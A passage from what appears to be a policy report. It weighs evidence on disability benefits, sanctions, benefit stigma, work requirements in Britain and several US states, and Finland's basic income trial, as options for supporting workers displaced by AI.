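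Health probably explains much of the result, since most recipients are not borderline cases. But the trial is an imperfect test of how much the old rule discouraged work. Participants had already spent months or years out of work to get the benefit, and some of the damage from that wait may be permanent. Even before tax, they still lost half of each dollar they earned above the limit. Many may also have feared that working more would put their award at risk.

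Despite this result, an earnings limit could still be harmful in a new benefit. Someone who has just lost an office job has recent experience and contacts, so a rule that discourages part-time work could harm them more than it harms someone who has been on the rolls for five years.

### Offering help with finding a job

Practical help has done more than financial incentives. In supported employment, a specialist quickly finds a participant an ordinary job and keeps helping after they start, while the participant also receives mental health treatment. Taking part is voluntary, and nobody loses a benefit for refusing.

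*Disability Job Programs Get Mixed Reviews*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, describes Rachel Miller and Gina Livermore's review of three such efforts for people with mental health conditions. One was a two-year programme for people with schizophrenia, depression or bipolar disorder. When it ended, 60% of participants had jobs, compared with 40% of people who did not get the support, and participants earned about 50% more. They were still better off five years later. Yet none of the three efforts lastingly reduced the number of people on disability benefits. A Texas programme for people who had not yet applied for benefits reduced the number of people receiving them by 27% after one year, but most of that effect had gone by the sixth year.

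The Supported Employment Demonstration offered similar help to people under 50 with mental impairments whose claims the agency had refused. In the third year, those who received help earned an average of $553 to $590 a month, while the comparison group earned $395.

That last figure is a reason for caution about refusing claims to encourage work. The trial left out people with no interest in a job, so its participants should have been among the refused applicants most likely to succeed at work. Without help, they earned less than a quarter of the programme's current monthly limit, and they had no disability benefit to live on. The Hill article argues that the goal should be part-time or occasional work for people who can manage it, rather than full independence from benefits. Current rules allow recipients to work part time and keep their full payment, but some recipients in the research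 Miller and Livermore reviewed still named fear of losing their benefits as a barrier to working.

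## British disability benefits: tests, requirements, sanctions and a cut

Americans who receive disability benefits have few duties beyond medical reviews. By contrast, Britain requires some disabled claimants to attend interviews or prepare for work, and officials can sanction those who don't by cutting or stopping their benefit. Britain also reduced some disability payments in 2017 and 2026, partly to encourage work. A government supporting displaced workers would have to decide whether to use requirements backed by sanctions, lower payments, or neither.

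### Sorting claimants by capacity for work

Britain has separate benefits for lost earnings and for the extra costs of disability. The main benefit for extra costs in England and Wales is Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which goes to disabled adults whether or not they work. The main benefit for lost earnings is Universal Credit, a means-tested monthly payment for people with or without jobs. It has been replacing Employment and Support Allowance, the disability benefit that most of the British research covers.

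People whose health limits their work for more than 28 days may have to take the Work Capability Assessment, according to the government's *Universal Credit* guide. A private contractor runs the test, which gives points for difficulty with activities such as getting around or dealing with other people. The result puts each claimant in one of three groups. Citizens Advice's *Getting Universal Credit if you’re sick or disabled* explains what the two groups with limited capability must do. The amounts in the table are monthly payments for a single person aged 25 or over, before any help with rent.

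| Result of the test | What the claimant must do | Basic allowance | Health payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit for work | Look and prepare for work for up to 35 hours a week | £424.90 | None |
| Limited capability for work | Prepare for work, for example by training or writing a CV | £424.90 | Usually none |
| Limited capability for work and for preparing for it | Nothing | £424.90 | £217.26 for most new claimants, £429.80 for existing ones |

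Suppose Sam, who is 28 and has severe anxiety, has been in the bottom group since 2025 and receives £854.70 a month. If a new assessment found that Sam could prepare for work, the payment would fall by about half, to £424.90, and Sam would have to attend interviews or risk sanctions. Sam could lose more than £5,000 a year after a small improvement in health, even if that improvement made getting a job no more likely.

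### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

More than 800,000 additional people have joined health-related income-replacement benefits since 2019, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *International comparisons of disability benefits and disability employment*. The government responded in 2025 with a reform paper, *Pathways to Work*, and then the Universal Credit Act. Since 6 April 2026, most new claimants in the bottom group have received about half the old health payment. The government has frozen this new rate until 2029/30, while the basic allowance rises faster than inflation. According to Contact's *Further changes to Universal Credit health element rules from April*, existing claimants, terminally ill people and people who meet strict criteria for severe, lifelong conditions still get the higher rate.

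The government's *Universal Credit Bill UC rebalancing impact assessment* lists tackling "perverse work incentives" as one aim. Someone who joined the bottom group today would lose £217.26 a month by moving up a group, about half of what Sam would lose. But the reform reduces that loss mainly by paying less to people assessed as too ill even to prepare for work.

Ministers also wanted to tighten eligibility for PIP. CPAG's *Welfare reform health and disability benefits* explains that claimants would have needed at least four points on a single daily activity, so people with many smaller difficulties could have lost the payment. The government dropped this proposal and set up a review under the disability minister, Stephen Timms. It also plans to scrap the Work Capability Assessment from 2028, according to Rethink Mental Illness' *Welfare Reform Update*.

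The Timms Review reported on 24 November 2026 and recommended replacing PIP with a reformed cash benefit and a new assessment based on people's actual costs and needs. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Timms Review recommends overhaul of disability benefits system* (2026) announces that the government has accepted two of the review's proposals: a fast track for people with severe, well-evidenced conditions, and fewer repeat reviews for people who are unlikely to improve. Ministers intend to publish a White Paper, a formal statement of their plans, in the new year.

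### Requirements are common, but sanctions are rare

Many countries now require some disabled claimants to take steps towards work. *Benefits conditionality for disabled people* (Baumberg Geiger, 2017) compared several of these countries using more than 140 documents and 38 expert interviews. Most use sanctions only as a last resort. German offices imposed over a million sanctions in 2015, but only 8,700 were for missing an appointment with the medical or psychological service. Most countries publish no figures for disabled claimants, so much of the evidence that sanctions are rare is anecdotal.

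Britain and Australia were the exceptions. British sanctions peaked in 2014, when officials were confirming about 35,000 a year against people on the disability benefit. Even then, they sanctioned only about 3% of the claimants who had to prepare for work. Disabled people whom the test had found fit for work were in a worse position because they received ordinary unemployment benefit, which officials could stop entirely for between four weeks and a year. In 2014 they were also 26% to 28% more likely to be sanctioned than other unemployed claimants.

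Baumberg Geiger argues that requirements work as intended only if officials can tell what each person can do and have something suitable to offer. Denmark invests heavily in both. A team of four to six specialists in health, employment, education and social services considers each case. It can send the claimant to a work trial, a rehabilitation programme lasting up to five years, or a subsidised job, which is open to people who can work as little as an hour a week. Claimants must take part, but sanctions are rare. The Danish public has objected mostly to the programmes themselves, which have included at least one person who could work only half an hour twice a week.

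Norway's written rules are also strict, but its front-line staff are often unsure whether someone can work. They keep some claimants in activities mainly to gather evidence for a permanent disability pension. British staff also struggled to judge whether people could work, but imposed sanctions anyway. The Work Capability Assessment did not directly measure whether people could do the activities that staff then required of them. Private contractors had to refer people for a possible sanction even when they believed the person had a good reason for missing an activity.

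### Whether requirements get disabled people into work

Sanctions generally push unemployed people without disabilities into jobs faster, though often into worse ones. Baumberg Geiger found six studies that tested requirements or sanctions on sick and disabled people, and only the Norwegian one showed a clear increase in work.

| Country | What the researchers studied | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Weekly meetings and a compulsory return-to-work programme for people on sick leave | One week (5%) less in regular work in the first year and a similar loss in the second, but almost none by the third |
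| Sweden | A compulsory meeting for people on sick leave with vague diagnoses | More people later on disability pensions |
| Norway | A compulsory meeting after six months of sick leave | More people back at work and slightly fewer on disability benefits |
| Australia | Compulsory interviews for young disability claimants | More referrals to employment services, but no significant change in work or earnings |
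| Britain | Employment contractors that referred more disability claimants for sanctions | Less employment, with a loss that seemed to grow over time |
| Britain | Areas that sanctioned more disabled people on unemployment benefit | More disabled people neither working nor looking for work |

The Danish and Swedish studies were randomised trials, so their results are the most reliable, but they tested compulsory programmes and meetings rather than sanctions. Some of the Danish loss may have occurred because the compulsory activities left people less time to look for a suitable job or return to their old one.

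The first British study, by the National Audit Office, comes closest to testing sanctions themselves. Officials assigned claimants at random to contractors within each area, and some contractors referred far more people for sanctions than others. Contractors that referred many people may also have offered worse help, although the auditors adjusted for each contractor's overall performance. More sanctioning also raised employment among people without disabilities, who should also have done worse if the strict contractors had just been bad at finding people jobs.

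The second British study is weaker because it compared areas, which may differ in many other ways. The Norwegian study also relied on differences between places and over time, and nobody knows how strictly officials enforced the requirement.

### How a threat could reduce job-seeking

Sanctions make most sense for people who could work but aren't trying. Many disabled claimants don't know whether they can work, and may only find out by trying a job and risking failure. They need to be able to tell an adviser what went wrong. If the adviser can also start the process that stops their money, they may hide problems, do the minimum and avoid anything risky. Paul Gregg, who helped design the British system, said that anxious claimants "hunker down".

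Researchers on the Welfare Conditionality project heard accounts like this in interviews with 481 British benefit claimants between 2014 and 2017. They interviewed most of them two or three times, about a year apart. In *Work, welfare, and wellbeing*, Dwyer, Scullion and colleagues (2019) analysed the 207 who described mental health problems. They concluded that requirements backed by sanctions mostly failed to move these people closer to work, and often worsened their health and made a future job less likely. They want Britain to stop imposing such requirements on people with mental health problems.

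An earlier report from the project covered 56 disabled claimants, 21 of whom had been sanctioned. Those sanctioned said they had been too ill to attend an appointment or had not known about it, in some cases because a letter had gone missing. All of them thought the sanction was wrong.

Interviews like these are good evidence of how sanctions happen and how people react to them. A claimant can explain that a panic attack kept her from an appointment, where official records would show only an absence. But interviews cannot establish how common such cases are, or whether the same people would have found work without the threat of sanctions. The researchers recruited largely through charities, councils and housing providers, so their interviewees may have been in unusual difficulty. The interviews also took place in years when sanctions were near their peak.

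The National Audit Office's results fit the idea that threats reduce work, but they don't show that anxiety is the reason. In a survey of people on the disability benefit who had to prepare for work, 85% said they felt anxious about sanctions, but the sample was not representative. Baumberg Geiger thinks harm to mental health is likely because so many claimants and professionals report it, and calls for robust studies to measure the size of the average effect.

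### When illness is the only reason that counts

In *More than a mental health issue*, Irvine and Lovelock (2025) reread interviews with 70 people from the same project who had spoken at length about mental distress. Their distress was real and sometimes severe, but it was rarely the only thing keeping them out of work. Some were homeless or in debt, while others were caring for relatives, lived where there were few suitable jobs, or could not find transport or childcare.

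The benefit system gave them little chance to explain any of this. The main way to avoid a full work-search requirement was to prove ill health, so claimants with several problems had to present them as a medical problem. *Understanding mental health in the UK welfare system* (Irvine, Lovelock and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this may partly explain the rise in claims for mental illness. The study's 70 cases cannot show how much of the rise it explains, particularly as the researchers picked the people who used mental health terms most often.

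Stronger evidence comes from cuts to other benefits. When the government raised women's state pension age, the share of affected women on disability benefits rose from 11.4% to 12.3%, according to the IFS's *Do disability benefit claims rise when other benefits are cut?*. Claims also rose in 2016 after the government lowered its cap on total benefits for households without work. People on health-related benefits are exempt from that cap. Many of the new claimants were probably in the same position as Ray, the warehouse worker.

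Large-scale displacement could have the same effect. A former copywriter with moderate depression might not have thought of herself as disabled while she had a job. If unemployment benefit required her to spend 35 hours a week applying for jobs that no longer existed, and a health assessment could excuse her, she would have good reason to seek one. The government would then pay for medical assessments of people whose main problem was a lack of jobs.

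### The 2017 cut

People in the middle group, whom the test judged capable of preparing for work, used to receive £29.05 a week more than ordinary unemployed claimants. In April 2017 the government abolished this supplement for new claimants. The Chancellor, George Osborne, had called it a "perverse incentive" that discouraged work. Critics predicted that removing it would cause hardship and make some people less likely to find work.

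*Health, poverty and employment effects of cutting income replacement benefits* (Song, Piroddi and colleagues, 2026) used a national survey that followed the same households from 2010 to 2019. Its method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same years in a group the policy did not affect. For example, if poverty rises by 8 percentage points (from 20% to 28%) in the affected group and by 2.5 points (from 10% to 12.5%) in the other, 2.5 points of the first group's rise would probably have happened anyway, so the method attributes the remaining 5.5 points to the policy. This is right only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy.

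The researchers found that after the cut, people with long-term health conditions who had left a job were 5.5 percentage points more likely to be in severe poverty, meaning an income below 40% of the national median. Among those whose mental health had been good, the share who developed poor mental health rose by 8.9 points. The researchers found no significant change in how many people with health conditions moved into or out of work.

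Both estimates of harm are imprecise, with plausible ranges of 1.4 to 9.6 points for poverty and 1.1 to 16.7 points for mental health. Song and colleagues calculate that the reform may have pushed about 37,000 more people a year into severe poverty, but applying the poverty range to that total gives about 9,500 to 65,000.

The mental health estimate may also be too high. The survey group was everyone with a long-term condition who left a job, and many of them would not have claimed the reduced benefit. If only a quarter did, the cut would have had to harm the mental health of about 36% of those it affected to produce this estimate. That seems high for a cut of £29 a week, so the true effect may lie towards the bottom of the range, or something else may have worsened at the same time.

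The employment result doesn't rule out a small effect on work. The British supplement was worth roughly $2,000 a year. At the rate Gelber and colleagues estimated for American recipients, removing it might have raised employment by 2 or 3 percentage points, which a household survey could easily miss. Even then, nearly everyone who lost the money would have remained out of work.

The 2026 cut is larger, at about £212 a month compared with £126 in 2017, although the rise in the basic allowance offsets a little of it. It also affects people the test judged less able to work. The 2017 results therefore suggest that it will increase poverty and have little effect on employment.

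### Reassessment, mental health and suicide

Being tested again can be frightening even for people who keep their benefit, because they don't know the result in advance. Around the time Britain introduced the Work Capability Assessment, it began reassessing people already on older disability benefits. Barr and colleagues (2016), whose study Baumberg Geiger cites, linked these reassessments to suicides and worse mental health.

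Their study compared areas rather than individuals, so it cannot show that the people who died were those facing reassessment. Areas where officials reassessed more people may also have been hit harder by other cuts or by unemployment. Baumberg Geiger thinks much of the effect probably came from fear of losing the benefit rather than from work requirements, so a payment with no duties attached could cause similar anxiety if people had to keep proving they qualified.

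Government inquiries provide more direct but even less conclusive evidence. Of 49 inquiries into the deaths of benefit claimants, 10 concerned people who had previously been sanctioned. Nobody can tell from this count whether sanctions raised the risk of death without knowing how many similar claimants died who had not been sanctioned.

*Evaluating Recent Crackdowns on Disability Benefits* (Deshpande, Kaplan and Leigh-Wood, 2025) studied people who lost their disability benefits in an Australian crackdown. Those who lived alone did not earn more afterwards, and their use of strong mental health drugs rose sharply. Those who lived with family coped much better, because changes in the household's behaviour made up for more than half of the loss. A reassessment based only on a person's health would not account for this difference.

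### The case for stricter tests and more requirements

Supporters of requirements point out that many people on disability benefits have some capacity for work but don't take up voluntary help. The OECD, which advises mostly rich countries, has argued that claimants with partial capacity should have to cooperate with employment services, as unemployed people do. Claimants who find a job may benefit. *The impact on health of employment and welfare transitions* found that British claimants who moved from disability benefits into work between 2009 and 2013 had better mental health than those who stayed on benefits, even after adjusting for their better health at the start. But these claimants had found jobs, and most of the studies of compulsory programmes and sanctions found no increase in the number of people moving into work.

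PIP provides better evidence for stricter rules. Claimants can keep all of it when they work, so any effect on employment must come from having the money or the process of claiming it. Bouke Klein Teeselink and Georgios Melios compared regions where different contractors assessed claimants. Employment was 2.9 to 3.3 percentage points higher where assessments were stricter, according to King's College London's *Study finds well-designed benefits don't discourage people from working* (2025). Klein Teeselink and Melios suggest that strict assessors turned away some people who could work and had been claiming strategically.

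The same study also found contrary evidence from 2013, when PIP replaced an older benefit and the new criteria favoured some conditions over others. The share of people with existing mental health conditions who received a payment rose by 5.9 percentage points, but their employment did not fall. People with minor physical disabilities often lost their payments, and their employment did not rise. Some claimants may use the money for things that make work possible, such as taxis. Strict assessments may raise employment among people close to the borderline for qualifying, but the study gives little reason to expect that taking PIP away from a whole group would do the same.

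The think tank Policy Exchange would add requirements to PIP for younger claimants. Its *Sickfluencers and AI* summarises an earlier report, *For Whose Benefit?*, which proposed this and argued that the system fails "fiscally, technically or morally". Making PIP conditional would be a big change in its purpose. If a wheelchair user were sanctioned for missing an appointment, she would have less money to meet the same extra costs.

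Alan Milburn, a former health minister, goes further in a government-commissioned review published on 17 November 2026. He would end both PIP and the Universal Credit health payment for many under-25s, including people with anxiety, depression, ADHD or autism, and expect them to work or train. In return, they would have a legal right to a job, course or training place, along with health and employment support. Nearly a million young people in Britain are not in work, education or training. *The Milburn report and youth unemployment* (Gopal, 2026) reports that Milburn expects £5.8 billion of investment to bring 440,000 people into lasting work by 2036. The benefit changes would save £3.6 billion a year by 2036/37, but Milburn insists that the new support be in place before the cuts begin.

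Joe Hill of the think tank Re:State welcomes the plan. In *Re:Act Milburn Review* (2026), he argues that leaving the benefits system untouched would be more comfortable but wrong, because the system offers young people little incentive or opportunity to fulfil their potential. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation, an anti-poverty charity, supports the guarantees but opposes the cuts, because young people who cannot afford food or the bus to college will struggle to use the help. The New Economics Foundation sees little evidence that health benefits keep young people out of work and wants the government to create more jobs.

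Milburn's package resembles the Danish system more than the British one of 2014, since it would offer young people activities before requiring them to take part. But in the Danish trial, which covered people on sick leave rather than young people who had never had a job, even well-supported requirements reduced work for two years. The plan also depends on employers, who would receive £3,000 for each young person they hired. If AI removes many entry-level jobs, that subsidy may be too small to create enough new ones, and the young people would still have lost their health payments.

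## Stigma, paperwork and work requirements: who stops claiming

Many people who qualify for a benefit never claim it, or stop when a form or a new rule gets in the way. Most estimates put the take-up of American welfare benefits, the share of entitled people who receive them, at 40% to 80%, depending on the programme. A government supporting displaced workers would need to know who misses out, because if most of those people could manage without the money, a few hurdles would save public funds and do little harm.

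### Weighing a benefit against shame and effort

Economists used to have trouble explaining why anyone would turn down free money. In 1983 Robert Moffitt offered an answer by adding stigma, the shame or loss of standing attached to claiming, to the standard model of who takes up a benefit. Being on welfare has a fixed cost in this model, however large the payment. If the time and effort of claiming count as a separate cost, a person claims only when:

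value of the benefit > cost in shame + cost in time and effort

The value of a benefit depends on the recipient's need as well as the amount. Suppose Maya and Tom both qualify for $200 a month, but Maya is skipping meals and Tom has savings. The money is worth more to Maya. The table therefore scores everything in points of wellbeing.

| | Value of $200 | Shame | Time and effort | Net gain from claiming |
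|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 60 | 25 | 45 | −10 |
| Tom | 30 | 10 | 10 | +10 |

Tom claims and Maya doesn't, although the money is worth twice as much to her. Maya has depression, so forms and phone calls exhaust her, while Tom used to do paperwork for a living. She would claim if a simpler form cut her effort to 30 points, or if something cut her shame to 10.

The model assumes that people know about the benefit and weigh up whether to claim it, but many don't. Shame is also hard to measure. Economists have often blamed stigma when they could not otherwise explain why people didn't claim, and so can mistake ignorance or a badly designed form for shame. Surveys and experiments test for shame more directly.

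### Shame, other people's judgement and treatment by officials

A claimant may feel ashamed of claiming, expect her neighbours to look down on her, or feel humiliated by how officials treat her. The charity Turn2us measures these separately, as personal, social and institutional stigma, in *Appendices Benefits Stigma in Britain*. The three kinds don't always occur together, and they call for different remedies. Better-trained staff, for example, might make an interview less humiliating without changing what the neighbours think.

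*The stigma of claiming benefits* (Baumberg, 2015) reports a representative British survey from 2012. For any single benefit, between 10% and 19% of people reported each type of stigma, but 34% reported either personal shame or expected judgement for at least one benefit. Turn2us' *Benefits Stigma in Britain* reports that about one in four people gave a stigma-related reason for delaying a claim or not claiming. These figures are self-reported, and some respondents may never have had to decide whether to claim.

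Complaints about officials are more common among people who have been through the system. In a later survey of claimants, Turn2us' *Stigma in the System*, 64% felt that officials wanted to trip them up, and half came away feeling that they did not deserve help. Some respondents had cut back on food and heating, borrowed on credit cards or gone to a food bank rather than claim. Overall, 51% of claimants said claiming had damaged their mental health, compared with 64% of people on PIP. Part of that gap may reflect poorer health to begin with, since many people receive PIP for a mental health condition.

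Disabled people also have reason to expect suspicion from the public. An article on the London School of Economics (LSE) blog reports that the average respondent thought one in four out-of-work claimants was cheating, far above the official estimate. Only one in five people on disability-related benefits said their disability was usually obvious to someone passing them in the street.

In principle, the public is sympathetic to disabled people. The sociologist Wim van Oorschot compared European surveys in 2006 and found that people ranked the old as most deserving, closely followed by sick and disabled people, then unemployed people, with immigrants last. This ranking gives jobless people another reason to present their problems as medical, as some British claimants already do. Workers displaced by AI might get more sympathy than other unemployed people because they are plainly not to blame,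 but only if the public can tell that they lost their jobs to AI.

Turn2us reports that high levels of stigma are less likely in countries where benefits depend on contributions or citizenship than in countries that use a means test. Basic income, which has no means test, might therefore carry less stigma, although these countries also differ in many other ways. The charity found no evidence that people feel less stigma in areas where more of their neighbours claim, so claiming might not come to feel normal even if AI displaces many workers.

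### Changing the wording of an offer

In *Improving delivery of the social safety net*, Lasky-Fink and Linos ran two field experiments with 117,073 people to test whether a message could get more people to ask for emergency help with rent. Some American cities were struggling to distribute this aid. Some people received no message, some received information about the programme, and others received the same information in wording meant to reduce shame.

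Information alone raised requests for an application by 52%. Compared with plain information, gentler wording raised requests by about 18% and engagement with the message by 36%. If both effects held in one city, 100 requests would become 152 with plain information and about 179 with gentler wording. In two online experiments with 1,258 people, the gentler wording reduced the shame people felt about themselves but did not change their opinion of the programme.

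The effect of the wording on applications is less certain. The researchers' policy brief, *Improving Delivery of the Social Safety Net* (2024), describes it as only "directional", meaning the estimate is positive but could be due to chance. A request is also only the first step towards a payment. Still, sending information costs little, and the experiments suggest that many people were missing out because nobody had told them about the money.

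Making a benefit easier to claim can increase the stigma attached to it. *Stigma and the Social Safety Net* (Lasky-Fink, Linos and Wallace, 2026) reports four survey experiments with more than 11,000 Americans. Wider eligibility reduced stigma, but simpler access increased it, possibly because people thought an easy application would attract cheats. People who attached more stigma to benefits were also more likely to support rules that make benefits harder to get, and stigma explained more of the variation in these views than political ideology did. A simple form may therefore work best for a payment that nearly everyone can claim.

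### Arkansas: 18,000 people lose health insurance

A work requirement means people must do a set number of hours of work or a similar activity to receive a benefit. In 2018 Arkansas became the first state to enforce one in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Enrollees had to show that they had done 80 hours a month of work, training or volunteering unless they were exempt.

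More than 18,000 people, nearly one in four of those subject to the Medicaid work requirement, lost coverage in nine months before a federal judge ruled the requirement unlawful. Most had failed to submit the right paperwork in time, according to KFF Health News' *Trump's Medicaid Work Mandate Debuting in Nebraska to Much Dismay*.

Benjamin Sommers and colleagues surveyed low-income adults in Arkansas and comparison states and found no significant rise in employment under Arkansas's Medicaid work requirement. They estimated in 2019 that more than 95% of the people the rule targeted already met it or should have been exempt. If fewer than 5% were failing to meet the rule and nearly 25% lost coverage, at most about a fifth of those who lost coverage were people the rule was meant to remove.

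Many of the people who lost coverage under earlier work requirements had not known about the rules, according to research cited by Michigan Public (2026). Moffitt's model does not fit these people, because they never decided that the insurance wasn't worth the trouble.

### Virginia: half as many people on food aid

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) gives people on low incomes money for groceries. Adults under 50 without children or a confirmed disability could receive it for only three months in any three years unless they spent at least 80 hours a month in work, training or approved community service. Virginia suspended this rule during the Great Recession and brought it back in October 2013.

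*Employed in a SNAP?* (Gray, Leive and colleagues, 2021) compared people just under 50 with people just over 50, who were exempt from SNAP's work requirement. Disability insurance eligibility rules also loosen at 50, which could have distorted the comparison, but the researchers found no gap between the two groups while the work requirement was suspended.

After 18 months, the rule had cut the number of people receiving food aid by 53%. Among those already enrolled when the rule returned, the share still enrolled fell from 63.2% to 39.8%. By then, 29% of the group near the cut-off had a job in the state's wage records, so only some of them could have replaced the lost aid with wages. The typical person removed would have lost $189 a month, about two-thirds of their income.

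The researchers found no effect on employment and could rule out a rise of more than 3.5 percentage points. Even with a rise that large, nearly seven people would have lost food aid for every one who gained a job. The researchers did find some signs of higher earnings among people near an important income threshold. Mary Zaki, one of the researchers, told LAist that participants faced more immediate barriers to work than any disincentive from the benefit.

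Most people who left seem to have been unable or unwilling to meet the hours requirement, or unable to prove that they had met it. Extra paperwork was the main cause in Arkansas, but not here. Younger participants also had to renew more often under the rule, but participation fell by almost the same amount when the researchers compared people who had to renew equally often.

The next table shows who was most affected. Each figure is the share of people who left because of the rule, among those who would otherwise have stayed.

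| Characteristic | People with it | People without it |
|---|---|---|
| Homeless | 56% | 36% |
| Some earnings | 27% | 41% |
| Past record of disability | 12% | 48% |

People with a recorded disability did much better than others, probably because many could get an exemption. Exemptions are less help to people whose condition is undiagnosed or unrecorded. CEPR's *The Dismal Economics of SNAP’s Work Hours Test and Time Limit* argues that the work requirement still excludes many disabled people. Virginia's records cannot show how many, because they count anyone without a known disability as able to work.

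The Hamilton Project's *A primer on SNAP work requirements* (2026) reviews a wider range of evidence and similarly concludes that time limits like Virginia's greatly reduce participation without improving employment. It recommends largely or fully ending them. Older evidence on cash welfare is more favorable to work requirements. Gray and colleagues cite several studies in which such requirements raised employment, although total income fell because many households left welfare without finding a job.

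### Nebraska starts the national Medicaid rule early

A work requirement for Medicaid will apply nationwide from 1 January 2027. Certain adults aged 19 to 64 will have to complete 80 hours a month of work, community service or a work programme, study at least half-time, or earn enough to pass an income test. But CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, announced in November that states may wait until the end of June before denying or ending coverage for people who don't meet the requirement. Galewitz (2026) reports in *It’s the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* that states have until 11 December to decide whether to wait. Democrats plan to repeal the requirement when they take control of Congress in January, though President Trump could veto the repeal.

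Supporters expect the work requirement to help people out of poverty and save the federal government $325 billion over ten years. Forecasts of how many people will lose coverage by 2028 range from 3 million to 8.6 million.

The Medicaid work requirement exempts people who are "medically frail". The federal government defines this as having a condition that "significantly impairs" a person's ability to meet the requirement, according to PBS's *As states face stricter Medicaid work requirements, Nebraska is an early test*. Officials running a health insurance program must therefore judge people's capacity for work, as disability examiners do.

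Nebraska began applying its Medicaid work requirement to new applicants in May 2026 and to existing enrollees in July. Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump’s Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026) describes how the state searches medical records for signs of frailty, such as a cancer diagnosis combined with a recent hospital stay. New applicants can declare a condition themselves and name the provider treating them, without a doctor's note. However, KFF's *The Medical Frailty Exemption from Medicaid Work Requirements* notes that treatment takes time to appear in insurance records, so a recent illness may be missing.

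Nebraska considers the launch of its Medicaid work requirement a success. It reports that 86% of affected applicants met the requirement or qualified for an exclusion, and that 93% of existing enrollees kept their coverage. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) counts at least 1,090 people who had lost coverage or been refused it by the end of September. Of those who lost it at renewal, 92% had not provided information the state had asked for. Nebraska also turned away 4,434 applicants for "any other reason", and the centre does not know whether paperwork was the problem for some of them.

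Eli McCreary, a 64-year-old from Omaha, is one of the people the exemption should protect. He has kidney cancer, diabetes and a chronic lung disease, and says he cannot walk and can hardly breathe. In NPR's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026), he says he was told he had lost his coverage for not meeting the work requirement. He cancelled a scan and delayed an appointment about his cancer. A single mistake can therefore disrupt cancer care, though one case cannot show how often this happens.

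These early figures also leave out people who never applied because they assumed they would fail. Nebraska Appleseed, an advocacy group, believes there are many, but concedes in *Medicaid Expansion Work Requirements* that nobody can count them. The official in charge of the launch plans to use appeals as a key sign of wrongful removals, but people like Maya, who find forms overwhelming, may be the least likely to appeal. Iowa and Montana also planned to start early, according to KFF, but the first detailed results come from Nebraska.

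### Whether hurdles remove the right people

There is a serious economic argument for making benefits harder to claim, because officials cannot easily see who needs help. Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 1982 that a hurdle could reveal who does. Someone with a secret full-time job would have to give up wages to attend a daily work scheme, while someone with no job would give up only free time. If the first person stopped claiming, the government could pay more to the second. Some economists have argued that stigma could also deter people who don't need the money, provided that they feel more shame about taking it than people who do.

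The argument works only if the hurdle is easier for needy people than for others, and for Maya and Tom it is harder. In Virginia, homeless people and people without earnings were more likely than others to lose food aid, so the rule removed many of those who needed it most. People with a history of disability were the one group that largely kept their aid, probably because of exemptions rather than because they found the hurdle easier.

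Arkansas and Nebraska provide weaker tests, because you can't tell from a missing form how much someone needed the insurance. Some people who did not reply may have found a job with health cover. But the Arkansas estimates suggest that most people who lost coverage had met the rule or should have been exempt, so the paperwork was a poor way to identify people who had broken it.

Better use of government data would prevent some of these mistakes. Nebraska says it can confirm about three-quarters of people automatically, and CMS is urging other states to do the same. This approach would help less if AI displaced many workers. Of the 2,449 Nebraskans who renewed their coverage through a qualifying activity, 97% met the requirement through their income. Payroll records make it easy to approve people with wages, but a displaced worker has none and would still have to prove that she was ill, studying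 or volunteering.

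## Finland and the Netherlands: benefits without the duty to look for work

When Arkansas and Virginia added work requirements to benefits, many people lost their benefits, with no detectable rise in employment. In trials, Finland and several Dutch cities instead stopped requiring some unemployed people, often out of work for years, to look for jobs. If such requirements push people into work, removing them should have lowered employment.

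### What Finland changed

In November 2016 about 175,000 Finns aged 25 to 58 were receiving the minimum unemployment benefit. Most had worked too little recently to qualify for an earnings-related benefit or had used theirs up. The social insurance agency chose 2,000 of them at random and, in 2017 and 2018, paid them a tax-free €560 a month instead, whether or not they found work. Those chosen could not refuse. The government had hoped to include people with jobs, but the tax authority could not prepare in time.

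The payment was about the same as the ordinary benefit after tax. Participants had no more money than before while they were out of work, so the trial cannot show how a larger income would have affected them. It changed two other things at once. Participants kept more of their pay if they found a job, and they no longer had to look for one (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2021, *Removing Welfare Traps*). Ordinary claimants had an interview every three months, usually a phone call of 10 to 20 minutes, in which they agreed on a plan such as applying for jobs or joining a training programme. They could lose their benefit if they did not follow the plan.

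Suppose Aino, an unemployed woman who faces the group's average tax rates, gets a full-time cleaning job at €2,000 a month.

| | Ordinary benefit | Basic income |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pay | €2,000 | €2,000 |
| Lost to taxes and withdrawn benefits | €1,310 | €850 |
| Gain from taking the job | €690 | €1,150 |
| Participation tax rate | 65.5% | 42.5% |

The basic income lowers Aino's participation tax rate by 23 percentage points and makes the job worth €460 a month more to her. Under the ordinary rules, the benefit shrinks by 50 cents for each euro she earns above €300, so without children she would have none left once she earned about €1,700. With the basic income, she keeps the whole €560. A part-time job at €1,000 would be worth only about €118 more than under the ordinary rules, because those rules would have let her keep much of her benefit.

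Many parents still had to look for work if they wanted to keep their full benefit. The ordinary benefit includes a supplement for children, so 42% of participants had been receiving more than €560. They could claim the difference only if they stayed registered as jobseekers and followed the usual rules.

### Little change in employment

In the first year, the comparison group worked an average of 49 days, and the basic income group worked 1.5 days more. The plausible range for this difference is from 2.3 days fewer to 5.4 days more, so the researchers could not detect any effect. The two groups' earnings were almost identical. In the second year, the comparison group worked an average of 77 days, and the basic income group worked 6.6 days more, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

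But Finland had changed the rules for other claimants in January 2018. Under its "activation model", unemployed people lost 4.65% of their benefit for three months if they had not worked at least 18 hours or spent at least five days in an employment programme in the previous three months. The rule applied in full to the comparison group, but for basic income recipients it applied only to the top-ups that some of them claimed. It also got a lot of publicity, which may have influenced both groups.

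Nobody can separate the effects of the basic income from those of the activation model. *Activation model made evaluating the basic income experiment more complicated* (Hämäläinen and Verho, 2020) puts the effect of the basic income at between one and a half and six days of work a year. The effect could be larger if the activation model had pushed the comparison group into work, but the evaluators found no sign of that.

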